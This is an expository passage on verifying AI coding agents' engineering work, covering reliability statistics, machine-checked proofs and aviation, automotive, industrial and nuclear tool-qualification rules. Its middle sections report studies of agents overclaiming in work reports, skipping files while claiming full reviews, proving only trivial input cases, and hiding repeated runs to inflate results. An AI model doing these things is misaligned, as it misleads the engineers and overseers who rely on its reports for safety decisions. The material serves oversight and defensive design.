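A reviewer that sees only the design can judge whether it is consistent, but not whether it matches what the customer asked for. Zietsman (2026) showed this with five short programs that apply industry rules, each containing one planted error. Four AI tools reviewed each program five times without seeing the rule. The table shows how many reviews found the error.

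| Rule that the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel program had swapped the reserves, which should be 30 minutes for jet aircraft and 45 minutes for piston aircraft. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and approved the program. Gemini found the error every time, so a second model from another developer would have helped here. None of the four models found the error in the diagnosis codes.

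Zietsman also wrote *executable specifications*, examples with a required result that a program can check automatically, and they caught all five errors. The comparison is biased in their favour because Zietsman knew where the errors were, and five programs are too few to estimate a rate, but the reasoning is sound. A second model can catch slips and supply public knowledge that the first one lacks. It can't supply a fact that appears only in the customer's documents, such as the 12-bar maximum in the vessel owner's order. Someone has to give the reviewer the order or turn it into a test.

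The specification must also come from outside the agent that does the work. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, but an agent that writes the specification can exclude the difficult inputs. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that had to prove a summing loop correct. Some proved it only for inputs of zero or below, where there is nothing to sum. Their proofs were valid, but a separate check on which inputs they covered rejected them.

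AI reviewers did well at finding such gaps. Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 pairs of packages, each containing a program and its proof. One package in each pair was sound and the other had a planted defect, but every proof passed. The AI auditor found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound packages, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 76%. The tasks were small and well defined, and the auditor had to check whether each proof covered the stated behaviour. A reviewer is much more likely to find gaps when it can compare the evidence with a clear request than when it has to guess what the customer wanted.

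### Reports that claim too much

The agent's summary may not match the test results, even when the results are current and the tests are right. Yang and colleagues examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

They also sorted 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or corrected after a user challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Most of these reports had some basis in fact. In one case, a software plug-in passed an agent's test with a stand-in for the real application, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start normally. It hung when the user tried it. A report that a bracket is strong enough would be similarly misleading if the agent had only shown that the simulation converged.

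Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their recorded actions. They asked agents based on twelve language models to review collections of files, such as a set of proofs or the code of a payments service. Each collection was small enough for the models to process in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, it either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

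Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%. Their reports are still more useful than false claims of completeness to a person signing off a design, who can see that someone still has to check the rest.

The researchers designed these tasks to demand thoroughness, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work. They suspect, but did not test, that training rewards reports that look successful and may even penalise admitting failure. When agents had to delegate parts of the review to other agents, they read more files, but most of the reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

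Agents can also pass a test without solving the problem it is meant to check. Tampering with the tests themselves seems uncommon in routine work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 coding steps by four agents and found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped, and no case where an agent's version of the tests passed but the original tests failed. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that agents cheat more on its hardest tasks, so the risk may be greater when an agent is struggling.

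*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training language models. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time. Epoch compared their results with a recent method that human researchers had invented and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

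Both agents' write-ups overstated their success. The agents had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both agents also presented existing ideas as new. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, which used up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

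If an agent repeats a noisy test and reports only the best score, an unchanged design can appear to have improved. Suppose the design scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten runs will average about 53, an apparent improvement of 6%. This could happen with fatigue tests, factory simulations or any other measurement that varies from run to run. A reviewer needs to know how many runs there were and see all the scores.

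### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

A harness can guard against most of these failures by separating the agent's workspace from the evidence. The agent needs to read the acceptance criteria and run the tests so that it can use the feedback to improve its work, but it doesn't need permission to change either. For the vessel, an engineer could put the stress limit and the maximum pressure of 12 bar from the owner's order in a file that the agent can read but not edit. If the agent thinks a criterion is wrong, it can ask the engineer to change it.

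Engineers should also keep some checks that the agent never sees. An agent that works against the same tests for hours may end up with a design that suits those tests and little else. A few extra load cases, which the harness runs only after submission, would show whether the design works more generally.

The solver should write all its raw result files and logs, including those from failed and repeated runs, straight to storage that the agent can't alter. A program, rather than the agent, can then copy the peak stress from the solver's file into the report. If the agent runs a noisy test ten times and reports only the best score, the stored files will still include the other nine.

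Software can also check the agent's prose against these records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses a language model to compare each claim in a report with the preceding log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found only 60% when simply asked to look for them. Such a detector would give a reviewer a good list of sentences to check first, but it would still miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

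Finally, a separate process should rerun the decisive checks. It starts from the submitted files on a clean machine, computes the fingerprint, runs the solver and extracts the results with its own script, much as the verifier did in Yoshioka's chip experiment. This catches outdated results, altered settings and figures the agent misreported. Small numerical differences between machines are normal, so engineers should decide in advance how close the two results must be.

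A rerun usually adds little time because only the final design needs one. For the stent, one more simulation would have added two hours to about thirty.

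## How much evidence is enough when failure could kill?

The rarer a failure has to be, the more evidence a claim about it needs, and testing alone can't support the strictest claims. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), the most frequently quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because if 1,000 aircraft each carried one system that just met the requirement, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

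### How long a clean test has to last

Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of λ failures per hour. It then has a probability of e^(−λt) of running for t hours without failing. To claim that the rate is no higher than λ, engineers need a failure-free test so long that a worse system would probably have failed during it. For a confidence level C, they set the probability of a clean test to 1 − C and solve for the time:

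t = −ln(1 − C)/λ

To support a claimed average time between failures with 95% confidence, a test has to run without a failure for about three times that long, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A claim of one failure per billion hours therefore needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

Some systems act only when something calls on them, such as the emergency shutdown of a reactor. For these, engineers count demands instead of hours. If the system fails on a fraction p of demands, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of handling n demands in a row, which gives:

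n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p)

To claim with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once per 10,000 demands, engineers need to see 29,956 consecutive successes. That is practical for some systems. If an agent wrote code to shut off the gas vessel's supply when the pressure gets too high, and each test surge took a minute, the test would take about three weeks. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

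The 95% means that a system worse than claimed would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It is easy to misread as the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers knew before the test.

Both formulas assume that the tests are a random sample of real use and that every failure gets noticed. Thirty thousand smooth rises in pressure provide little evidence about a sudden surge with a faulty sensor. Littlewood and Strigini add that engineers had no way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

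If the code fails on the 20,000th demand and the agent fixes it, the result is a new program, and the fix may have added a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except a long run of the repaired version without failures. If an agent improves the code every night, no version runs long enough to provide much evidence about it.

### Butler and Finelli's case against shortcuts

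In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They noted that companies can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such a system.

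One possible shortcut is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

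Several separately written programs could also vote on each answer. Suppose there are three, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. But if they share a fault and fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who assumed independence would then rate the system about 300 times more reliable than it is. The N-version experiments showed that independence is a poor assumption for software.

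Testing faster than real time is more promising for systems that rarely receive inputs. Butler and Finelli expected few real systems to benefit, though, because a slow system usually needs longer to process each input. They calculated that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing. A system receiving one input a month would need 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second.

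Computing power is far more plentiful now. Ten thousand computers could simulate 3 billion hours in a year if each ran 34 times faster than real time, which is conceivable for a simple controller in a simple simulated plant. An agent could set up those runs, but whether they would support the claim depends on how well the simulated plant matches the real one.

### Many clean runs of a blind simulation

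A simulation sometimes cannot reveal a particular defect, however many loads or inputs someone tries. For example, the computer model of the Hartford roof probably could not reveal buckling.

Imagine 1,000 new designs, of which 100 have a fatal defect. The simulation is blind to the defect in 5 of those 100. Unlimited runs would expose the other 95, and 905 designs would pass, including the 5 bad ones. The chance that a passing design has a fatal defect is therefore 5/905, or about 0.55%. In general, if d is the chance of a defect before any runs and b is the chance that the simulation is blind to it, the remaining doubt can't fall below:

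db/(db + 1 − d)

The table shows how the doubt falls if each run has a 1% chance of revealing a defect that the simulation can represent. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Clean runs | Remaining chance of a fatal defect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 4.2% |
| 500 | 0.62% |
| 1,000 | 0.55% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.55% |

The first thousand runs are very useful, but the next 999,000 add almost nothing. The remaining doubt, about 1 in 181, is far greater than one in a billion.

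A different kind of evidence can lower the limit. If a physical test would expose nine in ten of the defects that the simulation misses, one clean test would reduce the doubt from 0.55% to about 0.06%. A second simulator with different equations could also help, unless it omits the same effect. Engineers can rarely measure the chance that a simulation will miss a defect, but comparing earlier simulations with physical tests, as credibility standards require, gives them some basis for estimating it.

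The calculation matters more for agents than for human analysts because an agent can produce a million simulation runs with no failures with little effort. Anyone who receives such a report should ask what the simulation leaves out before asking how many more runs the budget allows.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a design before they test it. *Bayesian* statistics can take this knowledge into account because it starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. Littlewood and Strigini took this approach and reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli.

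They first considered an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving t more hours. A 1,000-hour test without a failure thus gives an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

Evidence from before the test can improve these odds. In a simple version of their formula, it counts as extra hours without failure. For an even chance of surviving a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the earlier evidence has to be worth 999,000 hours, so the test itself contributes almost nothing.

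A company might cite the record of its design method as evidence. If the method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, and nobody had an opinion about its success rate beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about a 92% chance of success, or a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The earlier projects also have to resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. If an agent does the design, even a new release of its language model could make the old record a poor guide.

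A later Bayesian argument starts instead from the probability that the program has no fatal fault at all. Suppose proofs and reviews justify putting this at 90%. After 1,000 hours without a fatal failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is at least 97%, whatever the failure rate would be if the program did have a fault. An observer who started with no knowledge would put that chance at 50%. Over a much longer future period, the 97% minimum falls towards 90%.

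This argument is useful for introducing a system gradually, because each period without failures supports a similar period of further use. It does not justify putting a new design into a thousand aircraft at once. The 90% figure also needs its own justification, and an agent's confidence in its own code would not provide it.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than people might hope. Littlewood and Strigini found that when a product comes from a successful process and has also passed a long test, the two together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, recommends statistical testing, but with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

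Often the practical solution is to add a safeguard that uses no code, so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. The gas vessel can have a spring-loaded relief valve. If the valve and the shutdown code each fail in one of every 1,000 surges, and they fail independently, both will fail together about once in a million surges. Testing the code to the one-in-1,000 level takes 2,995 demands without a failure. Independence is more plausible for a spring and a program than for two programs, but engineers still have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a blocked pipe that cuts both off from the vessel's pressure.

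### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, but a mathematical proof about a program can cover every input its statement allows, even when trying them all would take millions of years. In a *machine-checked proof*, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the definitions and assumptions.

Machine-checked proof suits agents well because the checker is separate from whoever wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the agent try again. When an agent writes a stress report that is plausible but wrong, the engineer has no such checker to reject it.

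Until recently, proofs took too much expert work for most projects. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe it as about 8,700 lines of code with a machine-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification requires. It took about two person-years to build and about twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*.

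Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's Claude model had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification firm, and the project took a few weeks.

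Many open-source projects already have fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues compiled each library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. Software then combined this program with mathematical models of the processor and the Linux operating system, and generated the statement to prove: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check.

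Claude wrote the proofs, typically about 600,000 lines each, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved the statement for the patched version. An agent could cheat by changing the program to do nothing, so that it can't crash, so the researchers penalised patches, logged them all and audited them. The work covered 239 fuzz tests and exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach.

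The drop in effort is remarkable, but the new proofs are not directly comparable to seL4's. The seL4 proof shows that the code does everything its specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash in one pattern of use, although some fuzz tests also check behaviour, such as whether a compressed file decompresses to the original.

### Where a valid proof can mislead

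Lim and colleagues constructed a small example in which a proof holds but a bug remains. A library reads data in chunks from a 64-byte store. The fuzz test opens the store, reads once and closes it, which never crashes on any input. But the library checks each request against the store's total size instead of the number of bytes left. A user who reads 40 bytes and then asks for 40 more will get 16 bytes from beyond the end of the store, possibly someone else's data.

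The proof is correct, but the theorem covers only one read. Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls, and have published such programs for 29 libraries. Proofs about these programs will be harder because an agent has to reason about sequences of any length.

The statement itself can be wrong in less visible ways. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, give an example from a study of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 45. The researchers gave one system the false claim that 3ˣ⁺² is 51, and the system's translation required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated claim has no counterexamples, and a checker would accept a proof of it. The summing-loop proofs in the previous section had a similar gap.

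A proof also depends on its model of the hardware. Anthropic's proofs apply only if the processor and Linux behave as modeled, and only to programs that do one thing at a time. For the gas vessel, an agent might prove that the code orders the supply valve to close whenever the measured pressure exceeds 11.5 bar. The valve could still stick, or the sensor could read 9 bar when the pressure is 13. Mechanical engineers can add steel to allow for an imperfect model, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no equivalent margin.

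The remaining doubt is therefore like the doubt about a blind simulation. If there is a 1% chance that the specification omits a fatal case, a perfect proof does not reduce that chance.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines but depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. People have to trust those 26,000 lines, 0.4% of the total, and can leave the rest to the proof checker. Reviewers therefore know where to look and have much less to read, though 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully.

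*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) proposes replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with a statement of the proven properties and the parts that everyone has to trust. This is good advice for an evidence package. A claim such as "no crash on any input under 64 megabytes, when called once" gives the person signing off something specific to question, which "verified" doesn't.

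### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single kind of evidence covers a whole design, so companies in several industries write a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. They divide the main claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each one and list the assumptions behind the claims. The table shows part of a safety case for the gas vessel's shutdown system.

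| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| The code orders the valve to close at any reading above 11.5 bar | Machine-checked proof | The proof uses the wrong units for the sensor |
| The installed system reacts in time | 2,995 random test surges without a failure | Real surges rise faster than the test ones |
| The wall withstands the pressure reached before the valve closes | Stress analysis and the water test | Corrosion thins the wall later |
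| The valve works in this gas | Records from similar plants | This plant's gas carries more dirt |

Its main advantage is that a reviewer can see why each piece of evidence is there. A proof, a simulation and a test report in separate folders may all be sound and still leave something unchecked. For example, if the code signals the valve to close at 11.5 bar but the valve takes four seconds to move, someone has to check how far the pressure rises in that time.

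But the format does not solve the problem of combining evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that people usually combine different sources of evidence informally and often unconvincingly. A diagram of claims can make a weak combination look rigorous. Suppose a case depends on 20 claims, each 99% likely to be true. If the doubts are unrelated, the chance that all 20 are true is about 82%, which is lower than most readers of a well-written document would guess.

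Critics also say that people who write safety cases tend to look for supporting evidence and pass over evidence against it, because their task is to show that the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found serious errors in the aircraft's safety case. It also found that people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for more than thirty years.

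Under the formula for test hours, field experience of 300,000 hours without a particular failure supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that a fleet has no more than about one such failure per 100,000 hours. Those hours alone don't support a stronger claim. The claim applies to the aircraft as they were during those hours, so later modifications and ageing parts weaken it.

Agents could make both weaknesses worse. A language model can write hundreds of pages of orderly argument in an afternoon, and if the same agent produced the design and the tests, its argument may repeat their mistakes. But a company can also have a second agent look for ways each claim could be false. For the vessel, that agent might point out that the sensor's pipe could freeze. An engineer can then settle the matter with a cheap physical test, which no number of extra simulation runs would replace.

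## What do safety standards require before AI-produced work is accepted?

Safety standards require more checking as the possible harm grows, whether a person or an agent did the work. As Littlewood and Strigini argued, testing can't demonstrate the very low failure rates that airliners need, so the standards for critical software mostly prescribe how carefully people develop and check it. An agent may also count as a tool that needs its own approval.

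### How standards grade the possible harm

Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers assign software to one of five levels based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a list of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. Some objectives need independent checking.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Needing independence | Tests must exercise |
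|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, with possible injuries or a much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount of code |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount of code |

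A company that meets all 71 objectives has shown that it worked carefully, but it can't use the software's level to estimate how often the software will fail.

IEC 61508, the control-system standard, sets numerical targets through four safety integrity levels (SILs). If a gas vessel's shutdown system has to meet SIL 2, it must fail on fewer than one demand in 100. The limit is one in 1,000 for SIL 3 and one in 10,000 for SIL 4. Engineers can estimate how often valves and relays fail at random. Software doesn't wear out, so its level determines which methods the standard recommends. For example, the standard "highly recommends" specifying the software's requirements mathematically only at SIL 4.

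Under the car standard, ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4) and for how hard it is for the driver to stay in control (1 to 3). A table in the standard then sets the safety level, with the same result as adding the ratings. A total of 10 means level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 mean levels C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that turns by itself at motorway speed would score 10, so an agent's steering code needs far more checking than its code for the radio.

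### What the highest aircraft level adds

Level A, like levels B and C, requires *tracing*. Engineers link each system requirement to more detailed software requirements, then to the code that implements them and the tests that check them. The links run in both directions, so a reviewer can also find code with no matching requirement. This is useful with an agent, which may add a function that nobody requested.

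*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose an agent writes code for an aircraft's ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift after landing so that the wheels grip the runway. In a simplified requirement, the spoilers deploy if the pilot has armed them and the left or right wheels are on the ground. Each of these three conditions can be true or false, which gives eight combinations.

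Level C requires every statement to run at least once, and a single test in which the spoilers deploy could do that. Level B also requires a test in which they stay shut. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests for this decision. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than the 1,024 needed to cover every combination.

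Level A has only two objectives that level B lacks. One is MC/DC. The other requires engineers to verify any code that the compiler adds when it turns source code into machine code, if that code can't be traced to the source.

Independence accounts for more of the difference between the two levels. Under DO-178C, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer performs it, and a tool can do the equivalent work. The standard also advises against having the same person write the code and the tests for the detailed requirements. The wording refers to a person, but having one agent write both plainly defeats the purpose.

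### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a company must qualify any tool it uses to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, by the testing-tool vendor LDRA, gives the reason for the rule: people should be able to trust the tool at least as much as the work it replaces.

*DO-330 Introduction*, a guide from the consultancy AFuzion, explains that verifying the output means carrying out the verification process in Section 6 of DO-178C. That process covers reviews, analyses and tests, so an engineer who only skims an agent's code and finds it sensible has not verified it.

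A companion document, DO-330, sets out how to qualify a tool. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (2013) notes that engineers can also apply it to ground-based software, complex electronic hardware and other fields. *DO-330 and Software Tool Qualification* quotes a definition of a tool as a program, or part of one, that helps people develop, transform, test or analyse software. This definition is broad enough to include an AI agent that writes or tests code.

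As AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains, three criteria and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL). TQL-1 is the most demanding.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when its result also justifies skipping another step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
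| Miss an error, when no other step is skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-1, the tool's developer has to document its requirements, design, code and tests about as thoroughly as for level A software. For TQL-5, the company using the tool mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs, which it can do without the developer's internal records. The demands on checking tools are lower because a fault in one does harm only if the software contains an error that the tool misses and no later check finds.

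### An agent that writes flight-control code, then judges it

Suppose the agent's spoiler code is level A, because spoilers that deployed in flight could bring down an aircraft. At first, the agent only writes the code. Engineers who took no part in writing it review it against the requirements and write the tests, and a qualified tool measures test coverage. The agent could insert an error, but the company still performs every required check, so it doesn't have to qualify the agent, even if nobody knows how reliable the agent is.

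Now suppose the agent misreads the requirement and writes code that needs the wheels on *both* sides to be on the ground. In a crosswind, an aircraft often lands on one side first, so the spoilers would deploy late. Four tests achieve full MC/DC of the wrong code:

| Armed | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | The agent's code | The requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Deploys | Deploy |
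| No | Yes | Yes | Stays shut | Stay shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stays shut | Deploy |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stays shut | Deploy |

The engineers took their expected results from the requirement, so the last two tests fail and reveal the mistake.

The company then asks the agent to write the tests as well. If the agent repeats its misreading, it will expect the spoilers to stay shut in the last two tests. All four tests will then pass with 100% coverage, which does not measure whether the expected results are right. DO-178C has a separate objective for checking that test procedures are correct. An independent engineer who compares each expected result with the requirement can still catch the mistake. With that check in place, the agent still needs no qualification, so the company doesn't have to write the tests itself but still has to read them.

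Finally, the company lets the agent review the tests and decide whether the code has passed. Because the agent now automates a verification step and no person checks its verdicts, the company must qualify it for this job at TQL-5, or at TQL-4 if its verdict also justifies dropping another step, such as the human code review.

Removing the human check can also mean that an agent that needed no qualification to write code now needs it. Unless the company qualifies the agent as a judge, nobody has properly verified the code, so the company would have to qualify the agent as a code generator at TQL-1. Companies have no realistic way to do this for agents based on today's language models, because nobody can trace a model's billions of learned parameters to requirements.

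It is safer to have a person approve the expected results and a qualified program compare them with the code's actual output. The agent can still propose tests and suggest why one failed.

### How the car and industrial standards classify tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 combines two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL). *Tool impact* is 2 if a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and 1 if it could not. *Tool error detection* is the confidence that the company would prevent or notice such a fault, from 1 (high) to 3 (low). A tool with an impact of 1 is always TCL 1, and a tool with an impact of 2 takes its TCL from the detection rating.

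A tool at TCL 1 needs no qualification. For tools at the other levels, the standard lists four methods: relying on experience from earlier use, assessing how the developer built the tool, testing the tool itself, and developing the tool under a safety standard. For the most safety-critical car software, the standard recommends the last two over the others. Experience from earlier use is weak evidence for an agent whose language model keeps changing.

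IEC 61508 classifies tools by what their output can affect. A class T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the running program. A T2 tool, such as a test program, can miss a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that ends up in the program. The table shows how the three standards would apply to an agent.

| Agent's job | DO-178C | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
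|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that others fully verify | No qualification | TCL 1 | T3 |
| Writes code that nobody reliably checks | TQL-1 for level A | TCL 3 | T3 |
| Gives test verdicts that nobody checks | TQL-4 or TQL-5 for level A | Up to TCL 3 | T2 |

Good checking of a tool's output can remove the need to qualify the tool in an aircraft or car project, but under IEC 61508 a code-writing agent stays in class T3 however well people check its work. The company needs evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification. Without that evidence, it must have effective measures against faults the tool could introduce. Full verification of the code is an obvious candidate, so in practice the three standards require much the same thing.

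IEC 61508 also requires companies to qualify each new version of a tool, although they may reuse earlier evidence if the differences are small enough. If a supplier updates an agent's language model without notice, the agent could stop meeting this requirement. A company should therefore keep the same versions of the model and the harness throughout a project.

### Separate checkers at nuclear plants

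Criterion III of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix B to Part 50* requires a company to verify that a safety-related design is adequate, for example by a design review, an alternative or simplified calculation, or a test. "Individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design" must do this, although they may work for the same company. If the company relies on a test instead of the other methods, it must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

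Suppose an agent simulates the stress in a steel frame that supports a cooling pipe. To check the result, another engineer could review the model, estimate the stress with a beam formula, or test a prototype under load. The formula is quick and does not depend on the agent's model. A similar formula would have exposed the wrongly fixed ends of the floor beam.

A separate check matters even more when an agent has trimmed a design to save material. Lara, Tifft and colleagues warn in *Design Control*, a guide for NRC inspectors, that a design can lose its safety margins without anyone readily noticing.

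A second agent probably could not be the separate checker, because Criterion III's phrase "individuals or groups" most naturally means people. Other parts of Appendix B support that reading, since they require training for personnel who do safety-related work and records that identify the inspector. Nuclear Engineering International summarises a study that found that most NRC requirements specify only that someone or something must complete an action, not that a human must do it, but Criterion III is harder to read that way.

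NRC's *Quality Assurance Requirements for the Design of Nuclear Power Plants* (1976) disqualifies a checker who is the designer's immediate supervisor, specified a single design approach, ruled out certain design considerations, or set the design inputs. In a system where one agent coordinates the others, the coordinator may meet most of these conditions. If it misreads a vessel's maximum pressure as 10 bar and passes that figure to both the designer and the checker, the checker starts from the same wrong figure as the designer.

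A checking agent that reads the owner's order itself would be more independent, especially if it runs on another developer's model, though different models still share some mistakes. It makes sense to use such an agent to run the alternative calculation, but an engineer who did not work on the design should choose the method, confirm the inputs and take responsibility for the check.

Nuclear companies also have a counterpart to tool qualification, called *commercial-grade dedication*. Lara and colleagues describe how a buyer identifies the critical characteristics of an ordinary commercial product and verifies them by inspection, test or analysis. US companies also use this process for commercial design and analysis software. For a finite-element solver, one critical characteristic might be its accuracy on problems with known answers. Critical characteristics would be much harder to list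 for an agent, because its job changes with every request.

### Where regulators stand on AI as an engineering tool

Regulators working on AI have focused mostly on AI inside products, such as a neural network that helps an aircraft recognise a runway. The rules for such a network don't determine how to treat an agent that writes ordinary aircraft code, because the finished aircraft contains no AI.

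Aviation already has a rule that covers AI agents that write code. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), refers companies to Section 12.2 of DO-178C for tool qualification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also recognises DO-178C. The criteria in Section 12.2 depend on what a tool does, not the technology inside it, so they apply to an agent as to any other code generator. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety and EASA's guidance on machine learning are mainly about AI in aircraft and their operation.

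The standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a document, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, that directly addresses AI tools. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a 2026 committee draft, which could still change a good deal, with an annex on AI-based software tools. According to Siddique, the annex treats each AI output as correct or incorrect and focuses on whether people can catch the errors, which is close to the reasoning in ISO 26262. An earlier ISO/IEC report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469 (2024), had already distinguished AI inside a safety system from AI used only to develop one.

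The NRC began reviewing its rules in 2023. The review covered more than 500 regulatory guides, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that it found potential gaps in 71. Many of the gaps concern AI that would operate or monitor a plant. The most important gap for design work is that the guidance generally lacked enough detail for evaluating calculations that use AI. For emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, the regulations call for physics-based models. A learned surrogate model could not simply replace one, but an agent that sets up and runs an accepted physics program might be easier to justify.

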